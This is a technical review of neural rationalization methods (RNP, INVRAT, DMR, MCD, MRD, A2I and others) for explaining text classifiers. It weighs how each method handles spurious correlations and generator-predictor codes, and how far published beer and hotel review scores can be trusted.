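Both later methods are far more robust than RNP. A2R's failure on palate may have a cause other than interlocking, because selecting with soft attention alone also failed there, and that method should be immune to interlocking.

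On the ordinary beer and hotel benchmarks, DAR improved on DMR in all six aspects, but the DAR paper leaves FR out of that comparison. The published scores average 60.8 for DAR and 60.6 for FR, so FR did about as well without a full-text classifier or any alignment loss.

DAR's optimum also requires the rationale to be as informative as the full text. In the gueuze model, only the smell and overall sentences together meet that requirement. If the length limit allows just one sentence, a frozen classifier that adds up the evidence from each sentence would output 90% for either one, so DAR couldn't choose between them.

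### PLMR: matching losses in a pretrained model

Rationalization often works worse with large pretrained language models. In Liu and colleagues' test on beer appearance, RNP with BERT had an F1 of only 20.5. DAR with BERT reached 72.8, below the 79.8 it reached with a smaller network. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how these models mix information between words, which makes the words' representations so similar by the last layer that the generator can hardly tell relevant words from irrelevant ones.

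Their method, PLMR, divides a single pretrained model in two. The first seven of BERT's 12 layers form the generator, which discards words in stages, and the remaining layers form the predictor. The predictor classifies both the rationale, with loss $\mathcal{L}_r$, and the full text, with loss $\mathcal{L}_x$. Both parts of the model learn from the combined objective

$$\mathcal{L}_r+\mathcal{L}_x+\lambda h(\mathcal{L}_r-\mathcal{L}_x)+\Omega(m),$$

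where $h$ is an increasing function. PLMR therefore aligns only the sizes of two losses, and doesn't compare features or label probabilities.

PLMR's matching term has the same form as INVRAT's penalty but a different effect. For the smell sentence, INVRAT's gap is zero, but PLMR's is 0.21 bits because the full review predicts the score better than that sentence alone. PLMR's gap falls to zero if the rationale also includes the overall sentence, so the term rewards the generator for adding a correlate.

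Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and suggest either $h(t)=t$ or an exponential function. With $h(t)=t$, the full-text loss cancels out and the objective becomes $2\mathcal{L}_r+\Omega(m)$, which involves no matching. They don't specify which function produced their results.

A rationale is part of the full text, and extra words can't increase the true uncertainty about the label. Yuan and colleagues' explanation of the term is therefore also questionable, because they expect a good rationale to leave less uncertainty than the full text, which contains irrelevant words. A trained predictor may still have a lower loss on the rationale if short inputs are easier to fit.

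They tested PLMR on beer reviews with correlated aspects, which makes the results more relevant to spurious text than those of FR and DAR. All the methods below used BERT and selected about 10% of the words. The figures are rationale F1, and those for RNP and INVRAT come from an earlier paper:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| INVRAT | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
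| PLMR without the full-text and matching losses | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

PLMR outscored INVRAT by 18 to 31 points, but the full-text and matching losses together contributed only 2 to 5 of those points. The rest of the lead must come from other parts of the design, most likely from selecting words in the middle layers, before their representations become too similar.

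## What do later methods do instead, and do they work better?

INVRAT needs environments that expose the correlate, and DMR passes on whatever correlates its teacher uses. Several later methods use neither environments nor a teacher. Some keep the MMI criterion and add a different penalty, some replace the criterion, and others only try to stop the generator and predictor from developing a shared code. Most of them score higher than older methods on the beer and hotel reviews. But most of those aimed at feature correlation assume that the label has no influence on the text, and the gueuze example violates that assumption.

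### Adjusting for a common cause

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a criminal case. A man punches another in a quarrel, and the victim falls and hits his head. The attacker tries to revive him, but he dies in hospital. The correct charge is manslaughter, but a classifier readily predicts intentional homicide, because that charge is more common and often appears with words about violence and death. The classifier ignores the words that point to negligence.

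Their method, Inter_RAT, treats this as confounding, in which a background factor $C$ influences both the text $X$ and the rationale $R$. The standard remedy is backdoor adjustment. It works out the relationship separately for each value of the factor, then averages the results using the factor's overall frequencies:

$$P(R\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(R\mid X,c)\,P(c).$$

The notation $do(X)$ means that someone sets the text instead of observing it. Yue and colleagues also adjust the link between rationale and label, where they attribute further spurious correlation to the sparsity penalty.

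In the model where brand reputation links smell and taste comments, a favourable taste comment makes a positive smell score 75.6% likely. Within each reputation group, the taste comment makes no difference, and a positive smell score is 82% likely for reputable brands and 18% likely for the others. Adjusting for reputation averages these two figures to 50%, so the taste comment no longer provides evidence about the smell score. A favourable smell comment still makes a positive smell score 90% likely after adjustment.

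This calculation requires a record of each brand's reputation. Yue and colleagues instead use the set of labels as a partly observed confounder, but a "positive" or "negative" label doesn't show whether a brand is reputable. Liu and colleagues likewise object that confounders are usually unobservable, and they found Inter_RAT's training very unstable.

The Inter_RAT paper reports F1 scores of 54.6 for appearance, 51.1 for aroma and 40.2 for palate on beer reviews with correlated aspects, with about 12% of the words selected, compared with 23.6, 37.6 and 24.0 for RNP. But when Liu and colleagues later trained RNP on such reviews, it beat Inter_RAT's published scores in eight of nine combinations of aspect and rationale length. Much of Inter_RAT's apparent advantage may therefore come from a badly tuned baseline.

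### Removing one word at a time

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, reward the generator for selecting words that are both necessary and sufficient for the label. For each selected word, their method CR considers the probability that the label would be $y$ with the word and something else without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same review, but the probability of both is at least the probability of the first minus the probability that the second fails. This gives a lower bound that the predictor can estimate:

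$$s_j=\max\big[0,\;P(y\mid Z)-P(y\mid Z\text{ without word }j)\big].$$

If the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 90% with the whole rationale and 60% without "pleasant", that word scores 0.3. CR adds the average of $-\log(1+s_j)$, times a weight $\mu$, to the usual prediction loss and sparsity penalty.

Whether CR excludes a correlate depends on how the correlate arises. In the brand model, if the rationale contains favourable comments on smell and taste, removing the taste comment leaves the probability at 90%, so the taste comment scores zero. Removing the smell comment lowers the probability to 75.6%. In the gueuze model, a rationale with favourable smell and overall sentences gives 98.8%, and removing either one gives 90%. Both sentences score 0.088, so CR can't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues' simulation covers only the easier case, in which the spurious feature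 is a noisy copy of a genuine one and has no separate link to the label.

In their main comparison, with BERT and about 10% of the words selected, CR had the highest F1 on all three beer aspects:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| INVRAT | 26.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 |
| CR without the new penalty | 26.8 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| CR | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |

CR builds on the existing method in the third row, so the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of the penalty. The effect is large for aroma and small for the other aspects.

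Zhang and colleagues also put a comma or full stop in front of each training review, with the choice of mark matching the label 80% of the time. For aroma, RNP selected 97% of these marks, INVRAT 40% and CR 38%. For palate, the figures were 56%, 7% and 3%. CR's lead over INVRAT is small, considering that INVRAT's environments were makeshift. The dataset lacked the ratings needed to construct them, so the researchers predicted those ratings from the text. The marks also matched the label at the same rate throughout the data, so there was no systematic difference for the invariance penalty to act on. INVRAT's advantage over RNP in this test must therefore come from something else.

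CR's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Fully testing a 20-word rationale would require comparing it with more than a million alternative selections. CR instead removes one word at a time, and tests only a random sample of words, but the researchers still consider it unsuitable for long texts. Testing single words also fails when two words convey the same judgment, because removing either one changes little and both seem unnecessary.

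SSR, which Yue and colleagues proposed in *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024), identifies the spurious clues, or shortcuts, that a rationale model has learned to select, then trains a model not to depend on them. It needs some texts with human-marked rationales to recognize the shortcuts, whereas the other methods use such texts only for testing. Ravuru and Srivastava's method for finding shortcuts doesn't need human-marked rationales, but nobody seems to have combined the two approaches.

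### Can a penalty have the right weight?

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, object to all methods that add a penalty to the MMI criterion. Such methods minimize a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(Z)=\mathcal{L}_{MMI}(Z)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{penalty}(Z).$$

Early in training, the generator may select noise, meaning text unrelated to the label. Under the MMI criterion alone, it can lower its loss by moving to either the causal text or the spurious text. A small penalty doesn't prevent the move to spurious text. A very large one does, but it dominates the loss, so noise may end up with about the same loss as causal text. Ideally, spurious text and noise would have the same loss, and causal text would have a lower one.

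The gueuze model can test this argument. Suppose the overall sentence matches the score 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, with half of all scores positive in each. INVRAT's loss for a rationale of one sentence, in bits, is then:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Smell | Overall | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 5.9 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 5.40 | 1.00 |

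The first half of the objection holds. Below a weight of about 5.9, the overall sentence gives a lower loss than noise, and a generator that starts from noise may move to it. The second half holds only in part. At a weight of 100, a generator that leaves the overall sentence lowers its loss by 4.4 bits if it moves to noise and by 4.9 if it moves to the smell sentence, so the two reductions are similar. But noise is 0.53 bits worse than the smell sentence at every weight, so moving from noise to the smell sentence still lowers the loss.

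Noise can compete directly with the smell sentence only if the penalty is inaccurate. In a batch of 500 reviews, chance produces gaps of roughly 0.003 bits, and at a weight of about 180 a gap that size would cancel the smell sentence's advantage. An extreme weight can therefore do harm, but in this example the range between 5.9 and 180 is wide.

Liu and colleagues call their analysis qualitative. They describe the generator's tendency to move from noise $N$ to causal text $C$ as

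$$g(N\to C)=\frac{\mathcal{L}(N)-\mathcal{L}(C)}{d(N,C)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the generator's parameters in the two states. They never measure this distance, and the formula compares only the start and end of the path. Interlocking arises because the loss can rise in between. They also assume that causal text is at least as informative as spurious text, which needn't be true if the spurious text is an effect of the label.

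Their experiments compare finished methods and don't vary the weight of a penalty. Zhang and colleagues did vary it for CR and found that performance changed little between weights of 0.01 and 1, although they advise against much larger weights. A workable weight doesn't seem hard to find, at least for that penalty.

### Requiring that the rest of the text add nothing

Liu and colleagues had already proposed a replacement for the MMI criterion in 2023, in their paper on d-separation. Minimum conditional dependence (MCD) requires that, once the rationale is known, the unselected text $X_{-Z}$ adds nothing about the label. Their measure of how far a rationale falls short is

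$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y|X)\,\|\,P(Y|Z)\big),$$

which is zero when the rationale and the full text give the same label probabilities.

The justification is a theorem about causal graphs. If the label has no effect on any part of the text, the unselected text is separated from the label exactly when the rationale contains all of the label's direct causes. One direction is simple to prove, because an omitted cause would still have an arrow to the label that nothing in the rationale could block. The other direction relies on the assumption that the label has no effect on the text. Selecting the full text also meets the requirement, so MCD keeps the usual length penalty.

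The predictor learns to predict the label from the rationale and, separately, from the full text. The generator learns only to reduce the divergence between these two predictions, not the classification loss.

MCD is closer to the MMI criterion than its name suggests. Averaged over all texts, the divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(Y|X)\,\|\,P(Y|Z)\big)\Big]=H(Y|Z)-H(Y|X).$$

The selection does not affect $H(Y|X)$, so minimizing the divergence is equivalent to minimizing $H(Y|Z)$, which is the MMI criterion. With perfect predictors, the two criteria rank all rationales in the same order. In the gueuze model, the smell and overall sentences each have a divergence of 0.21 bits under MCD, and the two together rank highest, with a divergence of zero.

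Any advantage of MCD over RNP must therefore come from how the networks learn. One test by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they repeated it with the strongest planted code for palate, MCD reached an F1 of 63.1, about the same as with a weaker code, while FR reached 51.0 and RNP 8.8. Training on full texts probably makes it harder for MCD's predictor to treat punctuation as a signal.

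MCD also worked with BERT, although many rationale methods fail with it. On filtered reviews for appearance, switching from a smaller network to BERT raised MCD's score from 80.1 to 87.1 but lowered FR's from 82.8 to 29.8. Liu and colleagues caution that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the settings, and they recommend comparing methods on small models.

### Requiring that removal change the prediction

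The 2024 paper starts from what remains after the removal of the rationale. Its criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), selects the text whose removal changes the label probabilities most:

$$\max_Z\;D_{KL}\big(P(Y|X)\,\|\,P(Y|X_{-Z})\big).$$

The idea is that removing noise or spurious text doesn't change the prediction as long as the causal text remains. Noise and spurious text would then both have a discrepancy of zero, with no penalty to tune.

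This is true in the brand model. Reputation $U$ influences the smell comment $C$ and the taste comment $S$, and only the smell comment influences the score. Therefore

$$P(y|c,s)=\frac{\sum_u P(u)P(s|u)P(c|u)\,P(y|c)}{\sum_u P(u)P(s|u)P(c|u)}=P(y|c).$$

The factor $P(y|c)$ doesn't depend on $u$, so it comes out of the sum and everything else cancels. The taste comment adds nothing to the smell comment, so removing it has no effect.

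In the graph that Chang and colleagues use, the score influences the overall sentence $X_2$. Leaving the palate sentence aside, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y|x_1,x_2)=\frac{P(y|x_1)\,P(x_2|y)}{\sum_{y'}P(y'|x_1)\,P(x_2|y')}.$$

The factor $P(x_2|y)$ now depends on the label. It cancels only if the overall sentence is equally likely for both scores, in which case the score wouldn't affect it. If both sentences are favourable, removing the overall sentence lowers the probability of a positive score from 98.8% to 90%. The equality can also fail for a correlate that isn't an effect of the label, for example if a hidden factor directly influences both the correlate and the score.

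When the palate sentence is included, removing either the smell sentence or the overall sentence causes a discrepancy of 0.13 bits. MRD therefore ranks the correct sentence and the spurious one equally, as the MMI criterion does.

Even in the brand model, MRD treats taste comments as noise only until the generator has found the smell comment. These are the average divergences in bits:

| Selected text | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
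|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.53 | 0 |
| Taste comment | 0.33 | 0 |
| Smell comment | 0 | 0.33 |
| Smell and taste comments | 0 | 0.53 |

MCD scores the taste comment above noise, which is Liu and colleagues' complaint about their earlier criterion. But once the generator has selected the smell comment, MCD doesn't reward adding the taste comment. MRD doesn't reward selecting the taste comment alone, but it does reward adding it to the smell comment, because the taste comment would still help predict the score if left out. If the length target leaves room for more words, MRD favours filling it with spurious text, as does 3PLAYER.

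The main assumption behind both criteria is doubtful for the reviews Liu and colleagues use to test them. They defend it on the grounds that annotators normally label existing texts, but the beer reviewers awarded the stars themselves and may have written their closing verdicts to match. An experimenter who adds commas or full stops according to the label clearly violates the assumption, as do the coloured digits that Liu and colleagues name as an exception. Their experiments don't include such punctuation.

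On beer reviews with correlated aspects, both criteria nevertheless did well. These are the F1 scores from the 2024 paper, which takes the Inter_RAT figures from Yue and colleagues:

| Aspect and approximate share selected | RNP | Inter_RAT | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 60.0 | 54.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Aroma, 10% | 43.5 | 51.1 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Palate, 10% | 52.4 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
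| Appearance, 20% | 73.5 | 68.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Aroma, 20% | 67.7 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Palate, 20% | 47.0 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |

MRD beat RNP in all 18 combinations of aspect and length, including those for the hotel reviews, by an average of seven points. Its lead over MCD was usually less than two points, but it was 10 points for short palate rationales. RNP's low score for short aroma rationales has a standard deviation of 21.7 over five runs, so at least one run probably failed completely. In the same table, INVRAT scores lower than RNP throughout, which conflicts with Chang and colleagues' results.

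Another drawback of MRD as a self-explaining method is that its predictor learns from full texts and from texts without the rationale, but never from the rationale itself. A classifier that predicts from the selected words alone would need additional training, and the 2024 paper reports no prediction accuracy. The paper therefore shows that MRD can find the words people marked, but not how well a classifier can predict from those words alone.

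*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) favours text that produces a large output in the final layer before the prediction, instead of judging a rationale by the label's probability. It reports that the MMI criterion has diminishing returns. Raising the probability of the correct label from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.85 bits, but going from 90% to 99% lowers it by only 0.14, so the generator gains little from selecting the rest of a relevant passage. The size of the output is meant to show which parts of the input the network can use. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and any part of the input that this matrix turns into zeros has no influence.

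This may give the generator a steadier signal, but the text a network can use isn't necessarily causal. A network trained on correlated beer reviews also learns to use comments about taste, so those comments would produce a large output too.

### Attacking the code

Liu and colleagues' 2025 method A2I addresses mask correlation instead. It adds a third network, the attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to select full stops from negative reviews. A second loss then teaches the predictor to treat whatever the attacker selects as uninformative. With two classes, the losses are

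$$\min_a\;H_c\big(1-Y,\,f_p(f_a(X))\big),\qquad \min_p\;H_c\big([0.5,0.5],\,f_p(f_a(X))\big),$$

where $f_a$ is the attacker and $f_p$ the predictor. The predictor also continues to learn from the generator's rationales.

An obvious worry is that the attacker could find genuine praise in a negative review, which would teach the predictor to ignore praise. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens. If a positive phrase is available in a share $P_1$ of the positive reviews and a share $P_2$ of the negative ones, the predictor settles on a probability of

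$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}$$

that the phrase indicates a positive label. If "delicious" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, this is 94%. As long as a positive phrase is at least as common in positive reviews, the result can't fall below 75%.

The same formula shows a limit of the method. Full stops occur in almost all reviews, so if the generator selects one from every positive review, the attacker can select one from every negative review. The predictor still gives a full stop a 75% probability of being positive. A2I therefore makes a code less rewarding than genuine evidence, but doesn't remove the reward entirely. CAR's counterfactual generator discourages codes in much the same way.

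The attacks show that the problem also occurs in ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alongside RNP, it succeeded very often on all three beer aspects without the second loss, but only about half the time with that loss. A successful attack isn't always evidence of a code, because some reviews contain both real praise and real criticism.

A2I can be added to any method with a predictor. On the filtered beer reviews, it raised F1 by an average of 4.4 points for RNP and 3.0 for FR over nine combinations of aspect and length. It also improved both methods on every hotel aspect, by 0.2 to 13.6 points. All these text results come from a single random seed, so the size of any one gain is uncertain, but an improvement in all 24 comparisons is unlikely to be luck.

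A2I isn't designed to address feature correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest it may help when a review praises one aspect and criticizes another, because the attacker selects the remark about the wrong aspect and the predictor learns to ignore it. Such reviews are scarce when aspects are strongly correlated. In the gueuze model, the smell and overall sentences contradict the score equally often, so the attacker weakens both to the same extent.

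GenSPP (2025) changes how the generator is found rather than what the predictor learns. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate generators, varies and recombines the best ones, and trains a separate predictor for each. A generator that switches to a better sentence therefore gets a predictor suited to that sentence, which prevents the two networks from getting stuck on a poor choice because each has adapted to the other. However, this requires training many predictors. The search also doesn't change which text predicts the label best, so it still doesn't favor the causal text over an equally informative correlate.

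### Comparison with a language model

A general-purpose language model can also quote the words that support a label. Liu and colleagues compared A2I with llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, in two ways. In one, they showed it two reviews with marked rationales as examples. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the labels, without any marked rationales. The table gives rationale F1, with about 10% of the words selected by FR with A2I:

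| Aspect | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer: aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

The small specialized networks did better on three aspects and the language model on the other three. The researchers didn't control how much text the language model selected. Its precision and recall imply that it selected about 10% of the words in beer reviews after fine-tuning, which makes those results roughly comparable, but only 5% to 6% in hotel reviews. Its hotel rationales were often more precise. For the service aspect, annotators had marked 77% of the words it selected, compared with 48% for FR with A2I, so its shorter selections lower its F1.

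The model scored poorly on the beer reviews when given two examples, partly because it didn't follow instructions. In one case it should have quoted a sentence about the beer's colour and foam, but it commented on the review's overall tone and quoted phrases about flavour and carbonation. Liu and colleagues used another language model to extract the quoted phrases and counted these as the rationale. After fine-tuning, about half of the answers on two of the hotel aspects contained no clear label, so they didn't report the model's classification accuracy.

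Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would find the right words. Even with a higher F1, a language model's quotations would not be equivalent to RNP's rationales, because the model processes the whole review before it answers, and words it doesn't quote can still affect the label.

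## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

Published scores conflict on whether INVRAT selects better rationales than plain RNP. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues list F1 scores for beer appearance in two tables, both with about 10% of the words selected. With recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, RNP scores 60.0 and INVRAT 36.2. With BERT, RNP scores 25.2 and INVRAT 36.7. These four scores come from three sets of experiments, so they are weak evidence that invariance harms small networks and helps large ones.

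### Where the numbers come from

Yue and colleagues produced INVRAT's score of 36.2 in 2023, in experiments where RNP scored 23.6. Liu and colleagues copied both figures in their 2023 paper. A year later, they kept the INVRAT figure but replaced RNP's with 60.0. They credit only the INVRAT figure to Yue and colleagues, so they presumably retrained RNP. The BERT scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained both methods and reported results with and without the continuity penalty.

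| Who trained the models | Training reviews | Encoder | RNP | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10,000, correlated aspects | Recurrent | 8.1 | 29.3 |
| Yue and colleagues | Original collection, 94% positive | Recurrent | 23.6 | 36.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Original collection, balanced | Recurrent | 60.0 | not run |
| Zhang and colleagues, no continuity penalty | Filtered, short | BERT | 20.0 | 26.7 |
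| Zhang and colleagues, continuity penalty | Filtered, short | BERT | 25.2 | 36.7 |

Every team that trained both methods found that INVRAT scored higher than RNP on appearance. RNP comes out ahead only when a newly trained RNP is compared with an earlier INVRAT result. The results for the other aspects are less clear. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, INVRAT led in seven of nine combinations of aspect and rationale length, but RNP led on aroma at the two longer lengths.

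Length can't explain why RNP's score rose from 23.6 to 60.0, because the new model selected only slightly more text (11.3% of the words against 10%) and its precision rose from 32.4% to 79.2%. The encoders also seem to have been about the same size.

Class balance is a more likely explanation. Yue and colleagues trained on the original collection, which has 202,385 positive and 12,897 negative reviews for appearance, while Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of each. In the original collection, a predictor that always answers "positive" is right 94% of the time, and the label's entropy is only 0.33 bits, so the generator has little to learn from. But imbalance can't be the full explanation, since Inter_RAT reached 54.6 on the unbalanced data.

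The learning rate may also matter. Yue and colleagues used 0.001. Liu and colleagues used 0.0001 for their own method, but don't state what they used for RNP or how many settings they tried. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

INVRAT's score is also incompletely documented. Yue and colleagues couldn't obtain Chang and colleagues' selection of reviews, and they don't describe how they divided the full collection into environments. A poor division could have lowered INVRAT's score. Better tuning might raise that score as much as it raised RNP's, or hardly at all.

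Across the nine combinations of aspect and length, the rerun RNP scores an average of 24 points higher than the old one, and MRD scores an average of nine points higher than the rerun RNP. Rerunning the baseline therefore changed the scores more than the new criterion did.

The baseline's scores changed even within one research group. In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained FR on the same correlated reviews. The plain RNP scores they reported a year later are better than those FR scores in six of nine combinations, although FR had beaten RNP on every aspect of the filtered reviews.

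Published error bars don't show how much scores depend on design choices. RNP's score of 60.0 has a standard deviation of 1.2 over five runs, which covers only different random starts with the same settings. Small design choices can matter more. When Liu and colleagues replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in MCD with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero in exactly the same cases, the change in F1 ranged from a gain of 4.9 points to a loss of 6.6.

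### The BERT scores

Zhang and colleagues trained only on filtered reviews of up to 120 words, which left less spurious text for INVRAT to avoid. They also had to build INVRAT's environments from predicted ratings.

INVRAT's lead is large only for appearance. With the continuity penalty, INVRAT led by 11.5 points on appearance, but by 1.2 on aroma and 2.2 on palate, where the standard deviations were between 2.0 and 2.6.

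The smaller leads also depend on how one computes F1. In Liu and colleagues' main tables, F1 is the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. Zhang and colleagues' F1 scores are up to five points lower than that formula gives, which is what happens if one computes F1 for each review and then averages. Applying the first formula to their published precision and recall gives:

| Aspect | RNP, as published | INVRAT, as published | RNP, recomputed | INVRAT, recomputed |
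|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 25.2 | 36.7 | 26.9 | 36.8 |
| Aroma | 32.0 | 33.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| Palate | 29.7 | 31.9 | 34.4 | 36.5 |

For aroma, the order of the two methods reverses.

A more basic doubt is whether RNP trains properly with BERT. In results that Liu and colleagues collected in 2023, RNP's score on filtered reviews for appearance fell from 72.3 with a recurrent network to 14.7 with BERT. Those models selected about as many words as the annotators had marked, and a random selection of that length would score about 18.5. The BERT score is below chance, which suggests that training failed. Comparing RNP and INVRAT in such conditions may show which is easier to train with BERT, but little about how well they avoid spurious text.

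Yuan and colleagues reuse these BERT scores for RNP and INVRAT in a comparison with PLMR, which they tested on reviews with correlated aspects. PLMR's lead over INVRAT is therefore based on scores from two different datasets.

### Has anyone rerun DMR?

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested DMR and RNP on the filtered beer reviews and found that DMR did no better overall. This appears to be the only rerun under common conditions. Their hotel scores for DMR match those Huang and colleagues had published to the last decimal on all three aspects, so they probably copied them. One of these scores was then copied into the 2023 paper.

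In new results from 2024, RNP scored 51.4 for location, 43.1 for service and 35.6 for cleanliness on the hotel data, an average of 43.4, with about 10% of the words selected. DMR's published scores have the same average, with slightly more text selected. DMR looked better than RNP in Huang and colleagues' own comparison, partly because the RNP scores available at the time averaged only 40.2.

Nobody seems to have trained DMR and INVRAT on the same data. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested INVRAT without DMR. Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper reports INVRAT scores only for beer reviews and DMR scores only for hotel reviews. DMR's published lead over INVRAT therefore still depends on INVRAT scores copied from experiments on harder data.

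### What agreement with annotators shows

Even if everyone used the same data and settings, F1 would measure only how well the selected words match the ones people marked. Liu and colleagues treat that match as a measure of causation, arguing that annotators assign the label by looking at the causal text. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of the beer data, where a labeller first marks the important phrases and then judges the sentiment from them.

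The beer reviewers gave the ratings, and the annotators only marked the text that discusses each aspect. A high F1 therefore shows that the selected words are about the right aspect. This is useful evidence against feature correlation when the spurious text concerns another aspect, but it is weak evidence of how the predictor uses the words.

Suppose annotators marked a 20-word sentence about aroma in every review. A generator could guess the label from the full text, then select the first ten words of that sentence for "positive" and the last ten for "negative". The predictor would need only the position of the words to recover the label. Precision would be 100%, recall 50% and F1 67, higher than MRD's best-known result of 65.7 for appearance at a similar length.

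Another weakness of the beer test sets is that almost all of their reviews are positive. Only 29 of the 877 marked reviews for aroma are negative. A generator could select the perfect passage from every positive review and a single dash from every negative one, and its F1 would still be about 98. Liu and colleagues found this kind of code in RNP's rationale for a negative aroma review. The hotel test sets are nearly balanced, so such a generator would score much lower on them. To detect the problem in the beer data, researchers would have to report F1 separately for the two classes, as Yue and colleagues did for Inter_RAT. They found somewhat better rationales for positive reviews.

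A faithful rationale can also score badly. If a classifier relies on a comma that someone added to each film review, a rationale consisting of that comma is faithful but has an F1 of zero. A developer would want to see that rationale because it exposes the classifier's fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg, in their work on social attribution, explain why people misread such cases. A reader who sees highlighted words assumes that the model found this evidence and then picked a label. That assumption is wrong when the generator picks a label first and then selects words to signal it, even though the predictor depended on those words. In addition to faithfulness, they therefore ask that the model's actual sequence of decisions match the one readers infer from the highlights.

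In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2022) dispute that a rationale must be the explanation for a prediction just because the predictor receives no other input. They call for stricter tests of whether these models are interpretable.

### Sufficiency measures the context

One alternative to F1 needs no human marks. Sufficiency compares a classifier's confidence in a label when it receives the full text with its confidence when it receives only the rationale:

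$$\text{suff}(x)=M(x)_j-M(r)_j,$$

where $M(x)_j$ is the probability of label $j$ given the full text $x$, and $M(r)_j$ is the probability given the rationale $r$. A value of zero means that the rest of the text adds nothing. A negative value means that it lowers the classifier's confidence.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned four small language models on six kinds of task, including sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. They then checked whether human-marked rationales with good sufficiency scores were easier for a model to identify word by word, and whether guiding a model's attention towards them improved its predictions.

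Sufficiency was unrelated to how easily models identified the marked words, and highly informative rationales were not likely to help a model classify correctly. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding text, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". This effect varies with the model. On average, the surrounding text raised BERT's confidence but lowered that of ModernBERT, a newer related model, possibly because rationales on their own are ungrammatical fragments, which models may process differently.

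Another drawback of sufficiency is that it can favour rationales that include spurious text, which INVRAT is meant to avoid. In the gueuze model, when the smell and overall sentences are both favourable, the smell sentence alone has a sufficiency score of 0.088, and adding the overall sentence improves it to zero. The measure would also favour DMR because of its output matching.

Human marks aren't a fixed standard either. In the hate speech data, several annotators marked the same posts and didn't always agree. Kamp and colleagues made one version of the marks with every word anyone had marked and another with only the words everyone had marked. The same selection can have high precision against the first version and low precision against the second.

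### Results on changed data

A more direct test is to change the data and check whether the model still works. Zhang and colleagues added punctuation marks to the training reviews but not to the test reviews, so a model that relied on the marks should be less accurate than one trained on ordinary reviews.

| Method | Aroma: marks selected | Aroma: accuracy lost | Palate: marks selected | Palate: accuracy lost |
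|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4% | 3.4 points | 55.7% | 2.0 points |
| FR | 41.2% | 1.5 points | 11.6% | 0.8 points |
| INVRAT | 40.3% | 0.3 points | 7.2% | 0.3 points |
| CR | 37.9% | 1.6 points | 3.0% | 2.7 points |

INVRAT lost the least accuracy for both aspects. CR selected the fewest marks but lost the most accuracy for palate, so the two measures rank the methods differently. However, the test set has only 200 reviews. At an accuracy around 80%, sampling error alone is nearly three points, so none of the accuracy losses in the table is clearly different from the others. The shares of selected marks differ by much more, and are better evidence that RNP is the most vulnerable of the four methods.

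F1 on ordinary reviews would not have predicted how often these methods select added punctuation. VIB, the method that CR builds on, had a higher F1 than FR for aroma, 30.1 against 28.0. But when the reviews contained added punctuation, VIB selected 97.6% of the marks, while FR selected 41.2%.

Zhang and colleagues' own measure of whether the selected words are necessary and sufficient did no better, since FR scored lowest on it. They suggest that FR selects words more cautiously and so misses some necessary ones, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with their procedure, which took the top 10% of words for every method.

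Text can also be added to attack a model, as Chen, He and colleagues (2022) did in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by inserting distracting text into inputs for five tasks. Rationale models, whose generator can in principle leave this text out, were often more robust than models that used the full input, but they did badly when the generator was sensitive to the position or wording of the inserted text. Training the generator on human-marked rationales didn't always help, another sign that closer agreement with people and greater robustness are separate goals.

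### A fair test of the two remedies

A fair comparison would train RNP, INVRAT and DMR on the same reviews, with the same encoder, length limit and number of tuning attempts. The validation reviews should contain the same spurious correlations as the training reviews, because reviews without them may not exist in practice. DMR's generator should receive the teacher's predicted label, since the true label could leak into the selection.

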